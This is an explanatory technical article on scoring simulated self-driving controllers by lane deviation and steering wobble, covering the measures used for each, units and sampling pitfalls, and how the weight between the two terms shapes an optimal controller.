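# Scoring safe driving in simulation by lane deviation and control wobble, and choosing the weight between them

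## What the penalty is and why it is used to stand for safety

In research on automated driving, a composite penalty is a single score for how a computer program drove a simulated car. It is the sum of two amounts added up over the drive, one for straying from the lane and one for abrupt changes in the controls, and a lower total is better. Engineers use these penalties to compare and tune driving programs and to train new ones. Some also treat a low total as a sign that the driving was safe.

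Driving simulation software computes, many times a second, how a car moves given the road, the laws of motion and the commands to its wheels and pedals. CARLA, an open-source simulator common in recent research, also generates the camera and laser-scanner readings a real car would collect. The controller is the program that turns what the car senses into steering, throttle and brake commands. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (1992), in *Experimental Automatic Lateral Control System for an Automobile*, describe the controller as one of four parts that automatic steering needs, along with a reference in the roadway, sensors on the vehicle and an actuator that turns the front wheels. In a simulator, the reference is usually a string of points along the lane centre. The controller drives the car from one end of the string until it reaches the other, leaves the road or runs out of time. At each time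 step, commonly a twentieth or a tenth of a second, the simulator logs the car's distance from the lane centre and the controller's steering command.

The penalty comes from that log:

$$J = D + \lambda W$$

J is the total penalty for the whole drive. D is the penalty for lane deviation. In a simple version, it is the sum of e² over all time steps, where e is the sideways distance between the car and the line it is meant to follow. W is the penalty for wobble, for instance the sum of the squared changes in steering angle from one step to the next. The coefficient λ (lambda) sets how much lane deviation one unit of wobble counts as. Since D and W have different units, λ also converts between them.

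Suppose a tight but twitchy drive has D = 4 and W = 10, and a looser, calmer drive has D = 6 and W = 2. With λ at 0.1, the twitchy drive has the lower penalty, 5 against 6.2. With λ at 1, it has the higher penalty, 14 against 8. The same two drives swap order as λ passes 0.25.

The same expression, with its sign reversed, is used in reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and reward. After each step, the controller receives a number called the reward, and it adjusts itself to increase the total over time. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes the reward as a single value that aggregates a set of objectives. J can therefore be used to score finished controllers or, as −J, to train new ones.

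### The case for reading it as safety

The argument for D is mostly geometric. A car that leaves its lane can hit a vehicle in the next lane, a barrier or a tree. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), a paper on steering by neural network, defines success in lane keeping as no part of the vehicle leaving its lane. The centre of the car can therefore move to either side of the lane's centre by up to half the difference between the lane's width and the car's, which is one metre for a two-metre car in a four-metre lane.

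The paper then converts the allowance into a steering tolerance. In a simple model of a car, a constant steering error Δδ steadily turns the car away from the lane direction, and the growing heading error carries it sideways. After T seconds the offset is roughly v²ΔδT²/2L, where v is the speed and L is the distance between the axles. The paper's fitted value for T, from simulated highway laps, is 1.85 seconds. At 20 metres per second, in a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, a steering error of about a quarter of a degree is enough to use up the one-metre allowance in that time, which is a good reason to watch e closely.

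*SafePlanner* (2026), which describes a search for hazardous behaviour in the planning software of automated cars, also uses lane deviation, measured from the target lane's centre, to assess the risk of hitting vehicles in neighbouring lanes.

The argument for W is that weaving can lead to loss of control or warn of it. Tyres can supply only so much sideways force, and a car that weaves uses some of it in one direction and then the other, leaving less for a tightening bend. Weaving can also show that a controller is becoming unstable. If it responds to each error with a larger correction the opposite way, the swings may appear in the steering before the car crosses a line. This argument holds for large or growing oscillations. It is much weaker for a tremor of a tenth of a degree on a dry, straight road, which uses almost none of the tyres' grip but still adds to W at every step. The constant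 steering error in the calculation above, which takes the car out of its lane in under two seconds, adds nothing to W while it lasts.

Then there is convenience. Counting crashes would be more direct, but a reasonable controller seldom crashes. If it crashes once in a thousand drives, a test of a hundred drives will show no crash at all about nine times in ten. A penalty that applies only on impact has another weakness, which Abouelazm and colleagues point out: it gives a near miss the same score as a drive that kept well clear. Lane deviation and steering changes, by contrast, yield a value at every time step. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of work in CARLA, marks this difference by listing collision terms as "sparse" and deviation, steering and jerk terms as "dense". (Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration.)

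A dense signal usually makes learning easier, because it gives the controller some guidance long before its first success or crash, but it is not always the better choice. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), in *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving*, tried lane penalties that grew with the distance from the route or with its square, and found that a flat penalty beyond two metres worked better.

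### From ride quality to reward

The two-term cost goes back at least to the highway automation projects of the early 1990s. In *Preview Control for Vehicle Lateral Guidance in Highway Automation*, Peng and Tomizuka (1993) set out to keep a car near the lane centre while maintaining good ride quality. They derived their controller by minimising a single quadratic cost that included both aims, each with its own weight. A quadratic cost squares the errors, so large ones count disproportionately. Its great practical advantage is that, for a car described by linear equations, the best controller can be calculated from it.

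In a 1992 report, Peng and colleagues describe using such a penalty on a real car, a Toyota Celica fitted with magnetic sensors. They drove it at up to 60 kilometres per hour over magnets buried one metre apart along the lane centre. The penalty included the tracking error and, for ride quality, the difference between the car's actual and desired sideways acceleration. It also had further terms, including one for the steering angle. The weights varied with frequency. In the report's settings, the weight on tracking error began to fall above about 0.7 cycles per second, while the weight on acceleration did not fall until about 30, so slow drift was penalised mainly as poor tracking and quick shaking mainly as poor ride quality.

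The car stayed within about 20 centimetres of the line at 50 kilometres per hour on a bend with a radius of 74 metres. The team judged the ride partly by what passengers felt, and concluded that the quadratic design was more comfortable than a conventional feedback controller. The acceleration term represented passenger comfort. The report attributes the expected safety benefit to "reliable and tight lane tracking".

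Control engineers still use the pair in this sense. *Trajectory Planning for Automated Driving using Target Funnels* (2025) penalizes steering input and deviation from the road separately, and its stated goal is to reduce erratic steering without losing tracking accuracy.

Tomizuka also co-wrote the 2019 reinforcement learning paper with Chen and colleagues, which combines the two penalties with other terms. Its reward has five parts: the car's speed, with a deduction for going too fast; a penalty of half the squared steering angle, "to improve driving smoothness"; a penalty of 10 for a collision; a penalty of 1 for straying more than two metres from the route; and a small constant penalty to discourage standing still. A successor by Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020), *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raised the collision penalty to 200,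 against 1 for being out of lane, and added a small penalty for sideways acceleration. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), critically examined the 2019 reward, among others.

A recent reward that comes close to the bare formula is that of Wu, Kirchner and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with MPC-PID Demonstration*. One version of it, for a controller that steers a car along a planned path in CARLA, reads:

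$$R_t = c_{\text{track}}\left(|v_t\cos\Phi_t| - |v_t\sin\Phi_t| - |v_t||d_t|\right) - c_{\text{change}}\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_t - \delta_{t-1})^2$$

Here v is the car's speed, Φ the angle between its direction of travel and its heading, d its distance from the planned path and δ the steering angle, all at time step t. The cosine term rewards forward speed and the sine term penalises sideways motion. The remaining terms, with the sign reversed, are a deviation penalty |v||d| and a wobble penalty of half the squared steering change, and λ is the ratio of c_change to c_track. Doubling the speed doubles the deviation penalty for the same offset. Summed over equal time steps, the deviation penalty is proportional to the area between the car's track and the planned path.

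Wu and colleagues include the steering term to limit steering fluctuation, and they describe the aim of the whole design as comfortable, efficient and robust control. They describe a separate rule as a safety precaution, under which the simulator sends the car back to the start when it is more than 1.5 metres off the path.

### What changes with the label

Most of the field still treats wobble as a comfort issue. The CARLA survey lists lane deviation as a safety term, and steering cost and jerk as comfort terms. Abouelazm and colleagues also put steering smoothness under comfort, but they put staying in lane under traffic rules. *CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026), a reward for urban driving, includes lane deviation in route following and abrupt control changes in smoothness. Its "safety" component mainly concerns choosing a speed that suits the curve.

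Papers do not always separate safety from comfort, though. *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* (2026) penalises distance from the track's centreline in a simulated racing game and describes the result as "safer, more comfortable driving behavior", without saying which of the two the penalty improves. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) goes further by counting discomfort as risk. Its risk score is a weighted sum of time to collision, minimum distance, lane departure, actual collisions and jerk, which the paper calls "comfort risk".

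Treating W as a measure of safety instead of ride quality changes the meaning of λ. When W stands for ride quality, λ expresses the designer's preference about how much accuracy to give up for a smoother ride. One designer may choose a high value for a bus with standing passengers and another a low value for an empty delivery van, and neither is mistaken. When both terms stand for safety, λ is a factual claim about how much danger a unit of wobble adds compared with a unit of the lane deviation term. Evidence about crashes could in principle show that claim to be false.

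Reading W as comfort or as danger also changes how sudden manoeuvres are judged. A hard swerve around a child in the road is acceptable if W stands for comfort, but has to be marked down as unsafe driving if W stands for danger. Abouelazm and colleagues raise the same worry about braking, noting that some rewards penalise hard braking for the sake of comfort, which may conflict with the safety objective.

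Designers who train controllers in traffic usually score crashes separately from lane deviation and control wobble. In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) give lane centring and steering a weight of 0.05 each, against 1.5 for speed, and replace the sum with −10 when there is an accident. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) puts jerk and steering rate in a comfort term, and counts collisions and lane violations in a separate safety cost that training must keep within a limit. These choices suggest that the designers did not expect good tracking and smooth steering alone to prevent collisions.

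### Proxy and target

J is a proxy for safety, meaning a measurable quantity used in its place. Safety here is roughly a low chance of death, injury and damage. No simulator logs that chance directly, but J is easy to compute. The substitution is harmless unless a drive with a lower J is more dangerous than one with a higher J.

One reason the penalty can diverge from safety is that its formula includes the car, the line and the steering, but no other road users. If a broken-down lorry is blocking the lane, a controller that holds the centre line with a steady wheel will hit the lorry without adding anything to D or W, while a controller that steers round it increases both.

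The roundabout tests by Chen and colleagues come close to this case. Their best controller reached its goal in 58% of 50 trials in dense traffic, and almost all the failures were rear-end collisions with the vehicle in front. They attribute the failures to the controller's input, which conveyed the speed of other vehicles only indirectly, so the reward may not have caused them. Still, a car can hit the one ahead while in the exact centre of its lane, so a score based only on lane deviation and steering changes would have captured little or nothing of what went wrong.

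J can also stop being a good proxy for safety where it used to be one. Among human drivers, drifting and jerky steering probably go with danger, because tiredness, drink and distraction cause all three. A controller does not get tired, and the other causes may have no counterpart in it either. Training it to lower J removes the drift and jerks directly, without necessarily making it safer. Data on J and crashes from ordinary drives is therefore weak evidence about the safety of a controller trained to lower J.

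## Measuring lane deviation and wobble

The formula J = D + λW doesn't specify how to calculate lane deviation D or wobble W. Engineers use several measures for each, and a drive that scores well on one can score badly on another. The weight λ sets how much wobble counts relative to deviation, so its value has no fixed meaning until the designer has chosen both measures.

### Lane deviation

The distance e depends on which point of the car it is measured from. *SAE Standards*, a documentation page for the driving-simulator analysis software Pydre, lists four options: the middle of the front bumper, the centre of the front axle, the centre of gravity and the car's spatial centre. When a car points three degrees away from the lane direction, e differs by about ten centimetres between two points two metres apart along the car's length. The list comes from J2944, *Operational Definitions of Driving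 Performance Measures and Statistics*, a standard that the engineering society SAE reaffirmed in 2023. J2944 requires researchers to state which point they used.

The simplest summary of a drive is the mean absolute deviation, the average of |e|. It counts each centimetre of deviation equally, however far the car is from the centre. A car that stays 0.4 metres off centre throughout therefore gets the same score as one that is perfectly centred for three-quarters of the drive and 1.6 metres off for the rest. If the car is two metres wide and the lane four, the steady car never touches a line, while the other spends a quarter of the drive 0.6 metres over it. *BLIP-FusePPO* (2025), a lane-keeping controller, uses a reward that falls linearly with |e| but adds a stronger penalty for large offsets.

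The mean square deviation, the average of e², separates those two drives, at 0.16 and 0.64 square metres. Its square root, the root-mean-square deviation, is in metres. In *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015) used it to test a lane-keeping aid in a simulator. In one scenario, the five drivers' average fell from 0.345 metres without the aid to 0.216 with it. They calculated it only between lane changes, because a deliberate lane change would otherwise count as a large error.

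A brief excursion can still have little effect on the average over a long drive. Spending two seconds of a ten-minute drive 1.5 metres off centre adds 0.0075 m² to the mean squared deviation, as much as driving the whole way about nine centimetres off centre.

The maximum deviation measures only the largest excursion, so a car that drifts 0.8 metres off centre once gets the same score as a car that stays there for the whole drive. A single glitch in the log can decide the score. Longer drives also tend to have higher maxima, so the comparison is only fair between drives of similar length. A high percentile is more robust, but the 95th percentile of |e| leaves out the worst 30 seconds of a ten-minute drive, which could include several crashes.

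Studies of human drivers often use the standard deviation of lane position, which measures spread around the car's average position instead of around the lane centre. A car that drives perfectly straight with two wheels in the next lane therefore scores zero, while cutting corners raises the score even when the driver does it on purpose. *Typical Values for Driving Performance* (Green, Cullinane and colleagues, 2004) collected 121 values from 36 studies, with a mean of 0.26 metres and a range of 0.13 to 0.85. Green and colleagues warn that many simulators have no crosswind and a flat road, so a driver can line the car up and let go of the wheel for as long as ten seconds. In such a simulator, a controller that hardly corrects at all could score well on both deviation and wobble.

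Time outside the lane is zero until the car crosses the boundary, so a car that runs along the inside edge of the marking gets a perfect score. The measure also treats a tyre's width over the line the same as a whole car's width, and it needs a definition of "outside". In *SAE Recommended Practice J2944*, Green counts 11 alternative definitions of lane departure in the standard. Green and colleagues' earlier review lists candidates for the edge of the car, from the wing mirror to the centreline of the tyre. The mirror sticks out four to six inches further than the tyre.

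Definitions of leaving the track vary widely in racing simulation. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) penalises the time that at least three tyres spend off the track, multiplied by speed. GT Sophy, Sony AI's controller for the same video game, incurs a penalty when any tyre is off. Learn-to-Race's *Task Overview*, which describes another racing simulator, counts one wheel off the track as unsafe and fails the whole three-lap run if two wheels are off at any point.

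A compromise is a penalty that is flat near the centre and steep near the markings. Innocenti, Lindén and colleagues (2017), in *Imitation Learning for Vision-based Lane Keeping Assistance*, measured the distance d from the side of the car to the nearest marking. The penalty is 0 when d is larger than the width w of a penalty zone, 1 when the car is over the marking, and in between:

$$p(d) = (\beta w)^{d/w} - \beta d$$

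The constant β sets how curved the penalty is. With w at 0.4 metres, a car halfway into the zone gets a penalty of 0.43 if β is 1, which is close to a straight line, and 0.18 if β is 0.1. Innocenti and colleagues simulated a car about two metres wide in 3.75-metre lanes, so it could move 0.475 metres to either side of the centre without penalty. This allows a driver to keep away from a lorry in the next lane, but it also allows a car to wander within that range. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also penalises driving near the edge, to stop its controller from following the boundary closely.

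The lane-centring reward of Zhang and colleagues, exp(−1.5e²), flattens out far from the centre. It falls from 1 at the centre to 0.22 at one metre and 0.002 at two. Beyond that, the reward barely changes whether the car drifts further or starts to come back, so this term gives the controller little guidance for returning to the centre.

### Wobble

The most direct measure of wobble is the change in steering angle from one time step to the next, taken as an absolute value or squared. Zhang and colleagues instead penalize the steering angle itself to encourage smoother driving, but this penalizes the car on every bend, however smoothly it steers. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists 21 papers with a steering penalty and only four with a jerk penalty.

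The total size of steering changes does not distinguish a zigzag from a steady turn. Changes of +3 and −2 degrees are a zigzag, and changes of +3 and +2 are a steady turn, but both add up to 5 degrees. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares each change with the one before it. The difference is 5 degrees in the zigzag and 1 in the steady turn. Dividing by the net movement, which is 1 degree in the zigzag and 5 in the turn, widens the contrast to 5 against 0.2. This measure gives only a small penalty to a driver who turns the wheel very fast, as long as the rate is constant.

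GT Sophy's reward deals with the problem with two steering penalties. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists one for the size of the steering change and another for changing steering direction many times in a short period.

A calculation shows why both penalties are useful. Suppose the controller can turn the steering by up to three degrees per step, the limit in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025). A swerve of six degrees and back then takes four steps and adds up to 12 degrees of steering change, with one change of direction. A tremor that flips the steering by 0.2 degrees at every step for 60 steps also adds up to 12 degrees, but with 59 changes of direction. If the first penalty is the sum of absolute changes, it is the same for both drives, and only the second penalty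 singles out the tremor. If the first penalty summed the squared changes instead, it would be 15 times as large for the swerve as for the tremor.

A reversal count measures how often the steering wheel changes direction, regardless of how fast it moves. Nishimura and colleagues count every sign change in the wheel's velocity, with no minimum size, so a tremor too small to feel counts as much as a lurch. Markkula and Engström (2006), in *A Steering Wheel Reversal Rate Metric*, set a minimum. Their method filters out fast noise, finds the points where the wheel is momentarily still, and counts each swing between such points, in either direction, that is at least as large as a chosen gap size. It then divides the count by the length of the drive in minutes. According to Markkula's *Steering wheel reversal rate metric implementation*, SAE has since adopted the method and its code in J2944.

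The gap size largely determines what the reversal count measures. Markkula and Engström analysed simulator and road drives in which people also did a second task. Drivers who had to look at a screen made abrupt corrections of two to six degrees when they looked back at the road, while drivers with a purely mental task made many small corrections, mostly under one degree. A gap size of three degrees suits the screen task, and 0.1 degrees suits the mental one. Both tasks increased reversals, but Markkula and Engström note that lane keeping generally got worse with visual tasks and better with mental ones. A high count can therefore come from a driver who is keeping the lane poorly or from one who is keeping it well.

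Lateral jerk measures the car's motion rather than its controls. In the simple car model used earlier to calculate steering, sideways acceleration is v²δ/L, so at constant speed the jerk is v²/L times the rate at which the front wheels turn. The same steering movement produces nine times as much jerk at 30 metres per second as at 10, and 81 times as much squared jerk. A penalty on steering changes is the same at both speeds, which is a real weakness if the drives include both car parks and motorways. Neither measure detects when a car takes a long, steady bend at the limit of its tyres' grip, because its steering and sideways acceleration are both constant.

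Jerk is also very sensitive to frequency. If a car weaves from side to side by a fixed distance, doubling the frequency multiplies its sideways acceleration by four and its jerk by eight. This mattered in a study by Innocenti and colleagues, who trained a neural network to steer by imitating human drivers and tested it in simulation on about 84 kilometres of Swedish roads. With the 0.4-metre penalty zone, the network's position was good about 99% of the time. A reference car that followed the exact lane centre was about 1.1 times as comfortable as the network's car by sideways acceleration, but almost five times as comfortable by jerk. The network computed each steering command without using the last one, so it switched rapidly between different commands.

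Their comfort measure has a jerk threshold of 1.8 metres per second cubed. Discomfort grows with the square of jerk up to that threshold and much more steeply beyond it. At twice the threshold the score is 11.4, where a plain square would give 4. *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver* (2024), on a simulated racing driver, goes further and penalises steering rate only above the highest rate in its human demonstrations, so constant fidgeting below that rate adds no penalty.

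Frequency-based measures start by splitting the steering signal into oscillations of different frequencies, using a Fourier transform. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, combine them into one number:

$$Sm = \frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i$$

Here M_i is the amplitude of the oscillation at frequency f_i, n is the number of frequencies, and f_s is the sampling frequency, the number of readings per second. Fast oscillations count more than slow ones of the same amplitude, so a slow weave across the lane can score better than a fine tremor that barely moves the car. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) compared Sm with the average change per step and found Sm more sensitive to small high-frequency differences that are hard to see in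 a plot of the signal over time.

Another way to measure wobble is the share of the signal's power in a high-frequency band. *Athena-WBC* (2026), on humanoid robots, reports a share of 0.063 for a controller trained without smoothing and 0.009 for a smoother baseline. A controller can lower this share without removing any fast movements by adding slow ones, which in a car would mean weaving more.

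### Units and sampling

Two terms can only be added if they have the same units. If e is in metres and jerk is in metres per second cubed, e² is in square metres and squared jerk is in square metres per second to the sixth power, so λ must be in seconds to the sixth power. If W is instead the squared steering change in degrees, λ is in square metres per square degree. Switching the log from degrees to radians makes W about 3,283 times smaller, so λ must be larger by the same factor to keep the penalty the same. A value of λ copied from another paper therefore can't be interpreted without the definitions of both terms.

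Some designers remove the units by dividing the deviation by a reference value. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) divides |e| by the width of the lane. This penalises the same deviation more in a narrower lane, though perhaps not enough. If a two-metre-wide car is 0.4 metres off centre, narrowing the lane from 3.75 metres to 3 raises the penalty by a quarter, but shrinks the gap between the car and the nearer marking from 47.5 centimetres to 10.

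The time step matters just as much. Suppose a simulator logs smooth steering every 0.05 seconds instead of every 0.1. The sum of e² doubles because it has twice as many terms. Each steering change is half as large, so its square is a quarter as large. There are twice as many changes, so the sum of their squares halves. Wobble then counts a quarter as much relative to deviation, and λ must be four times as large to restore the balance.

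If the controller adds a new random error to the steering at every step, the changes do not shrink with the time step, so halving the time step doubles both sums. Real steering mixes this jitter with smooth changes, so no single correction works for every controller. Dividing each change by the time step, to get a steering rate, solves the problem for smooth steering but makes jitter look worse at shorter steps.

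Jerk is the most error-prone measure, because computing it from logged positions takes three rounds of differencing, and each round magnifies small errors. If a simulator rounds positions to the nearest millimetre and logs them every 0.05 seconds, rounding alone can add jerk of about 10 metres per second cubed, several times the comfort threshold above. At a time step of 0.1 seconds, it adds about an eighth of that. Starting from the simulator's own acceleration values avoids two of the three rounds. Scaling by the time step is easy to get wrong, and one entry in a simulated steering contest run by the driver-assistance company comma.ai had a bug in it.

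Green and colleagues found that studies of lane position usually sample 5 to 60 times a second but seldom report the rate. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), a paper on robot arms, sets a good example by stating its time step of 0.05 seconds next to its jerk figures.

Sm also depends on the sampling frequency. Doubling the frequency at least halves the score of the same slow oscillation. Mysore and colleagues caution against comparing scores between different problems, and their results on four simulated tasks ranged from about 0.001 to 0.05. With the same formula, *Image-Based Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Car Racing* (2022) reports 93.47 for the steering of a miniature car without smoothing and 20.39 with it. The difference between 0.05 and 93 probably comes more from units and scaling than from how much the car shook.

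Measured wobble also depends on which steering signal is logged. In the Gran Turismo study with the three-degree limit, the game moves the steering gradually between the controller's decisions, so the change per frame is smaller than the change per decision. *Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control* (2026), which includes driving tests, calculates smoothness from the controls that the simulator carried out. These are better for judging what happened to the car, but if a filter smooths the controller's commands, they can hide how much those commands fluctuate.

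Summing penalties over time steps favours short drives, since a car that leaves the road after ten seconds has had little time to accumulate them. Averaging removes that advantage, but a failed controller that barely moves can still get a misleadingly good smoothness score, as *Beyond Task Success* (2026) warns for robot control. *Beyond Action Residuals* calculates smoothness from successful runs only and reports the success rate beside it, which would work for driving too.

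### An offset drive and a weaving drive

Two example drives have the same length and follow a straight road. In the offset drive, the car stays 0.4 metres to one side of the lane centre and the steering wheel never moves. In the weaving drive, the car swings 0.3 metres to each side of the centre, completing one cycle every five seconds (0.2 hertz).

The offset drive has a mean square deviation of 0.16 and no jerk. For the weaving drive, the mean square of a regular swing is half the square of its largest value, which gives 0.3²/2 = 0.045. Its jerk peaks at 0.3 × (2π × 0.2)³, or about 0.595 metres per second cubed, and half the square of that is about 0.177. The two penalties are equal when

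$$0.16 = 0.045 + 0.177\lambda$$

which gives a λ of about 0.65. With a smaller coefficient, the weaving drive has the lower penalty, and with a larger one the offset drive does. Anyone who reads J as safety has therefore decided which drive is safer simply by choosing λ.

The result also depends on the measures. The table assumes a car two metres wide, with 2.8 metres between its axles, in a 3.75-metre lane. The car's steering wheel turns 15 degrees for each degree the front wheels turn. The reversal count uses a gap size of three degrees.

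| Measure | Offset drive | Weaving drive |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute deviation (m) | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Mean square deviation (m²) | 0.16 | 0.045 |
| Maximum deviation (m) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Standard deviation of lane position (m) | 0 | 0.21 |
| Time outside the lane | 0 | 0 |
| Edge penalty with a 0.4 m zone | 0 | 0 |
| Mean square lateral jerk (m²/s⁶) | 0 | 0.177 |
| Steering reversals per minute at 20 m/s | 0 | 24 |
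| Steering reversals per minute at 30 m/s | 0 | 0 |

With maximum deviation and reversals as the two terms, the penalties at 20 metres per second are 0.4 for the offset drive and 0.3 + 24λ for the weaving drive. They are equal when λ is about 0.004 metres per reversal per minute, which is unrelated to the 0.65 above. At 30 metres per second, the car needs less steering to follow the same weave. The swing of the steering wheel shrinks from 5.7 degrees to 2.5, below the gap size, so no reversals are counted. The weaving drive then has the lower penalty at every value of λ, even though the car's sideways movement and jerk are the same.

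The offset drive does better under other measures of deviation. With the standard deviation of lane position, it scores perfectly on both terms. With time outside the lane or the edge penalty, the two drives tie on deviation, so if jerk is the wobble term, the offset drive wins for any λ above zero. The edge penalty gives a different result if the lane narrows to 3.5 metres. The offset car is then 0.35 metres from the marking, inside the penalty zone, while the weaving car never comes closer than 0.45 metres, so the ranking depends on λ again.

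## What the coefficient does to the controller

λ affects how finished drives are ranked, and it also determines how the car drives when engineers tune or train a controller to lower the penalty. For a simple enough car, a short calculation gives the best controller for every λ, how far a gust pushes the car and how much delay the controller can tolerate.

### The best controller for a simple car

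The car follows a straight road at constant speed, at a distance e from the lane centre. Its sideways speed is e′, its sideways acceleration e″ and its lateral jerk e‴, where each dash means "rate of change of". At constant speed, a controller that chooses the steering rate also chooses the jerk. If u stands for that choice, the model and the penalty are

$$e''' = u, \qquad J = \int_0^\infty \left(e^2 + \lambda u^2\right)dt$$

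Integrals replace the sums over time steps, so D is the integral of e² and W is the integral of u². λ is in seconds to the sixth power, as it was before with squared jerk.

Control engineers call this a linear quadratic regulator problem because the equations of motion are linear and the penalty squares its terms. Hespanha shows in *LQR/LQG Optimal Control* that the best u is a sum of fixed multiples of the quantities that describe the car's motion, here u = −(k₁e + k₂e′ + k₃e″). The proof splits the penalty into a part that depends only on where the car starts and a square that is zero exactly when u follows this rule, so no other controller can get a lower J on this model.

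It remains to find the three multipliers, and Bryson (1979), in *Some Connections Between Modern and Classical Control Concepts*, gives a shortcut. Motions of a linear system are built from terms of the form exp(st), which decay when the real part of s is negative. Since e is u integrated three times, the ratio of e to u for such a term is 1/s³. Bryson's equation multiplies this ratio by the same ratio with −s in place of s, adds λ and sets the total to zero:

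$$\frac{1}{s^3}\cdot\frac{1}{(-s)^3} + \lambda = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s^6 = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

The six solutions lie evenly spaced on a circle in the complex plane. The radius of the circle is

$$\omega = \lambda^{-1/6}$$

The best controller takes the three solutions that decay, which are −ω and ω(−½ ± i√3/2). Multiplying out the matching factors gives

$$(s+\omega)(s^2+\omega s+\omega^2) = s^3 + 2\omega s^2 + 2\omega^2 s + \omega^3$$

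Putting the control rule into e‴ = u gives s³ + k₃s² + k₂s + k₁ instead. The two expressions have to agree, so k₁ = ω³, k₂ = 2ω² and k₃ = 2ω, and the controller is

$$u = -\left(\omega^3 e + 2\omega^2 e' + 2\omega e''\right)$$

The first term steers the car back towards the line. The second opposes sideways drift, so the car does not cross the line at full speed. The third opposes sideways acceleration and straightens the wheels in time.

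The number ω is the speed of response, in radians per second. A λ of 1 gives an ω of 1, a λ of 64 halves it and a λ of 1/64 doubles it. If the car starts at rest a distance e₀ from the line, its path is

$$e(t) = e_0\left[\exp(-\omega t) + \tfrac{2}{\sqrt3}\exp\left(-\tfrac{\omega t}{2}\right)\sin\left(\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\omega t\right)\right]$$

The car first reaches the lane centre after about 3.8/ω seconds, overshoots by 8% of the starting offset and settles. In this model, the coefficient λ changes only how fast the best controller makes this manoeuvre, so the overshoot is 8% for every λ.

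### The trade-off curve

The path gives both costs. Squaring the bracket and integrating leaves three numbers, ½ from the first term, ⅔ from the product of the two and ½ from the second, which add up to 5/3. The jerk has the same form as the path, multiplied by ω³ and with the sign of the first term reversed. The product of the two terms therefore changes sign, and the sum is ½ − ⅔ + ½ = ⅓. Restoring the factors of ω gives

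$$D = \frac{5e_0^2}{3\omega}, \qquad W = \frac{e_0^2\,\omega^5}{3}$$

Halving D requires doubling ω, which multiplies W by 2⁵ = 32 and requires reducing λ by a factor of 2⁶ = 64. W increases by a factor of 32 because making the same correction in half the time takes eight times the jerk, and therefore 64 times the squared jerk, for half as long.

Take a starting offset of half a metre. With λ at 1, D is 0.417 and W is 0.083. With λ at 1/64, D is 0.208 and W is 2.67. Eliminating ω from the two formulas gives the trade-off curve, the set of best achievable pairs:

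$$W = \frac{e_0^2}{3}\left(\frac{5e_0^2}{3D}\right)^5$$

No controller can reach a point below this curve, and for any controller above it, another does better on D or W and no worse on the other. Lall draws the same picture for linear systems in general in his lecture slides, *Linear quadratic regulator*. With W on the horizontal axis and D on the vertical, all pairs with the same J lie on a straight line of slope −λ. The best controller for that λ is where the lowest such line touches the curve, and moving λ from zero to infinity traces out the whole curve. The formulas above agree, since a small change in ω changes D by −λ times the change in W. The coefficient is thus the rate at which deviation falls as wobble increases at that point on the curve, and it has the same role when a designer sets a hard limit on wobble instead.

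That price depends on what disturbs the car. Suppose it starts on the line but a gust has just given it a sideways speed v₀. The same method gives

$$D = \frac{3v_0^2}{2\omega^3}, \qquad W = \frac{3v_0^2\,\omega^3}{2}$$

With gusts, halving D only doubles W, and λ needs to be four times smaller instead of 64 times smaller. A designer testing the same controllers will therefore find that tight tracking adds a lot of wobble in tests with starting offsets but fairly little in tests with gusts.

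At the optimum, the deviation term makes up five-sixths of the total penalty J after a starting offset and half after a gust, whatever λ is. An engineer therefore can't conclude that λ is too small just because deviation dominates the total.

The sixth root also makes the controller insensitive to small changes in λ. Doubling λ slows the response by only 11%, so a search over values such as 0.8, 1 and 1.2 will produce three nearly identical controllers. The exponent depends on the wobble measure. If W penalised sideways acceleration, as Peng and colleagues did in their Toyota, there would be one fewer integration between the penalised quantity and lane position, and ω would be λ to the power −1/4.

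*Car driving at the limit by adaptive linear optimal preview control* (Thommyppillai, Evangelou and Sharp, 2008) reports the same pattern with a more realistic car, which can yaw and slide. Its controller also uses the shape of the road ahead. Raising the weight on tracking error relative to the weight on steering gives what the paper calls tight control, in which the car follows faster changes in the path accurately, with larger steering movements. Lowering it gives loose control. The paper describes the result as a family of controllers, one for each setting of the weight.

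### Too slow for gusts, too fast for delays

A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres of room on each side. Suppose a gust gives it a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second. The controller brings it back, but not before it has drifted some distance. Solving the equation of motion for this start, the largest deviation comes 1.55/ω seconds after the gust and is

$$e_{\max} = 0.885\,\frac{v_0}{\omega}$$

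With v₀ at 0.5, the car stays in its lane only if ω is at least 0.52, which requires a λ of at most about 50. Above that, a controller that minimizes its penalty steers smoothly but lets the wind push the car over the line.

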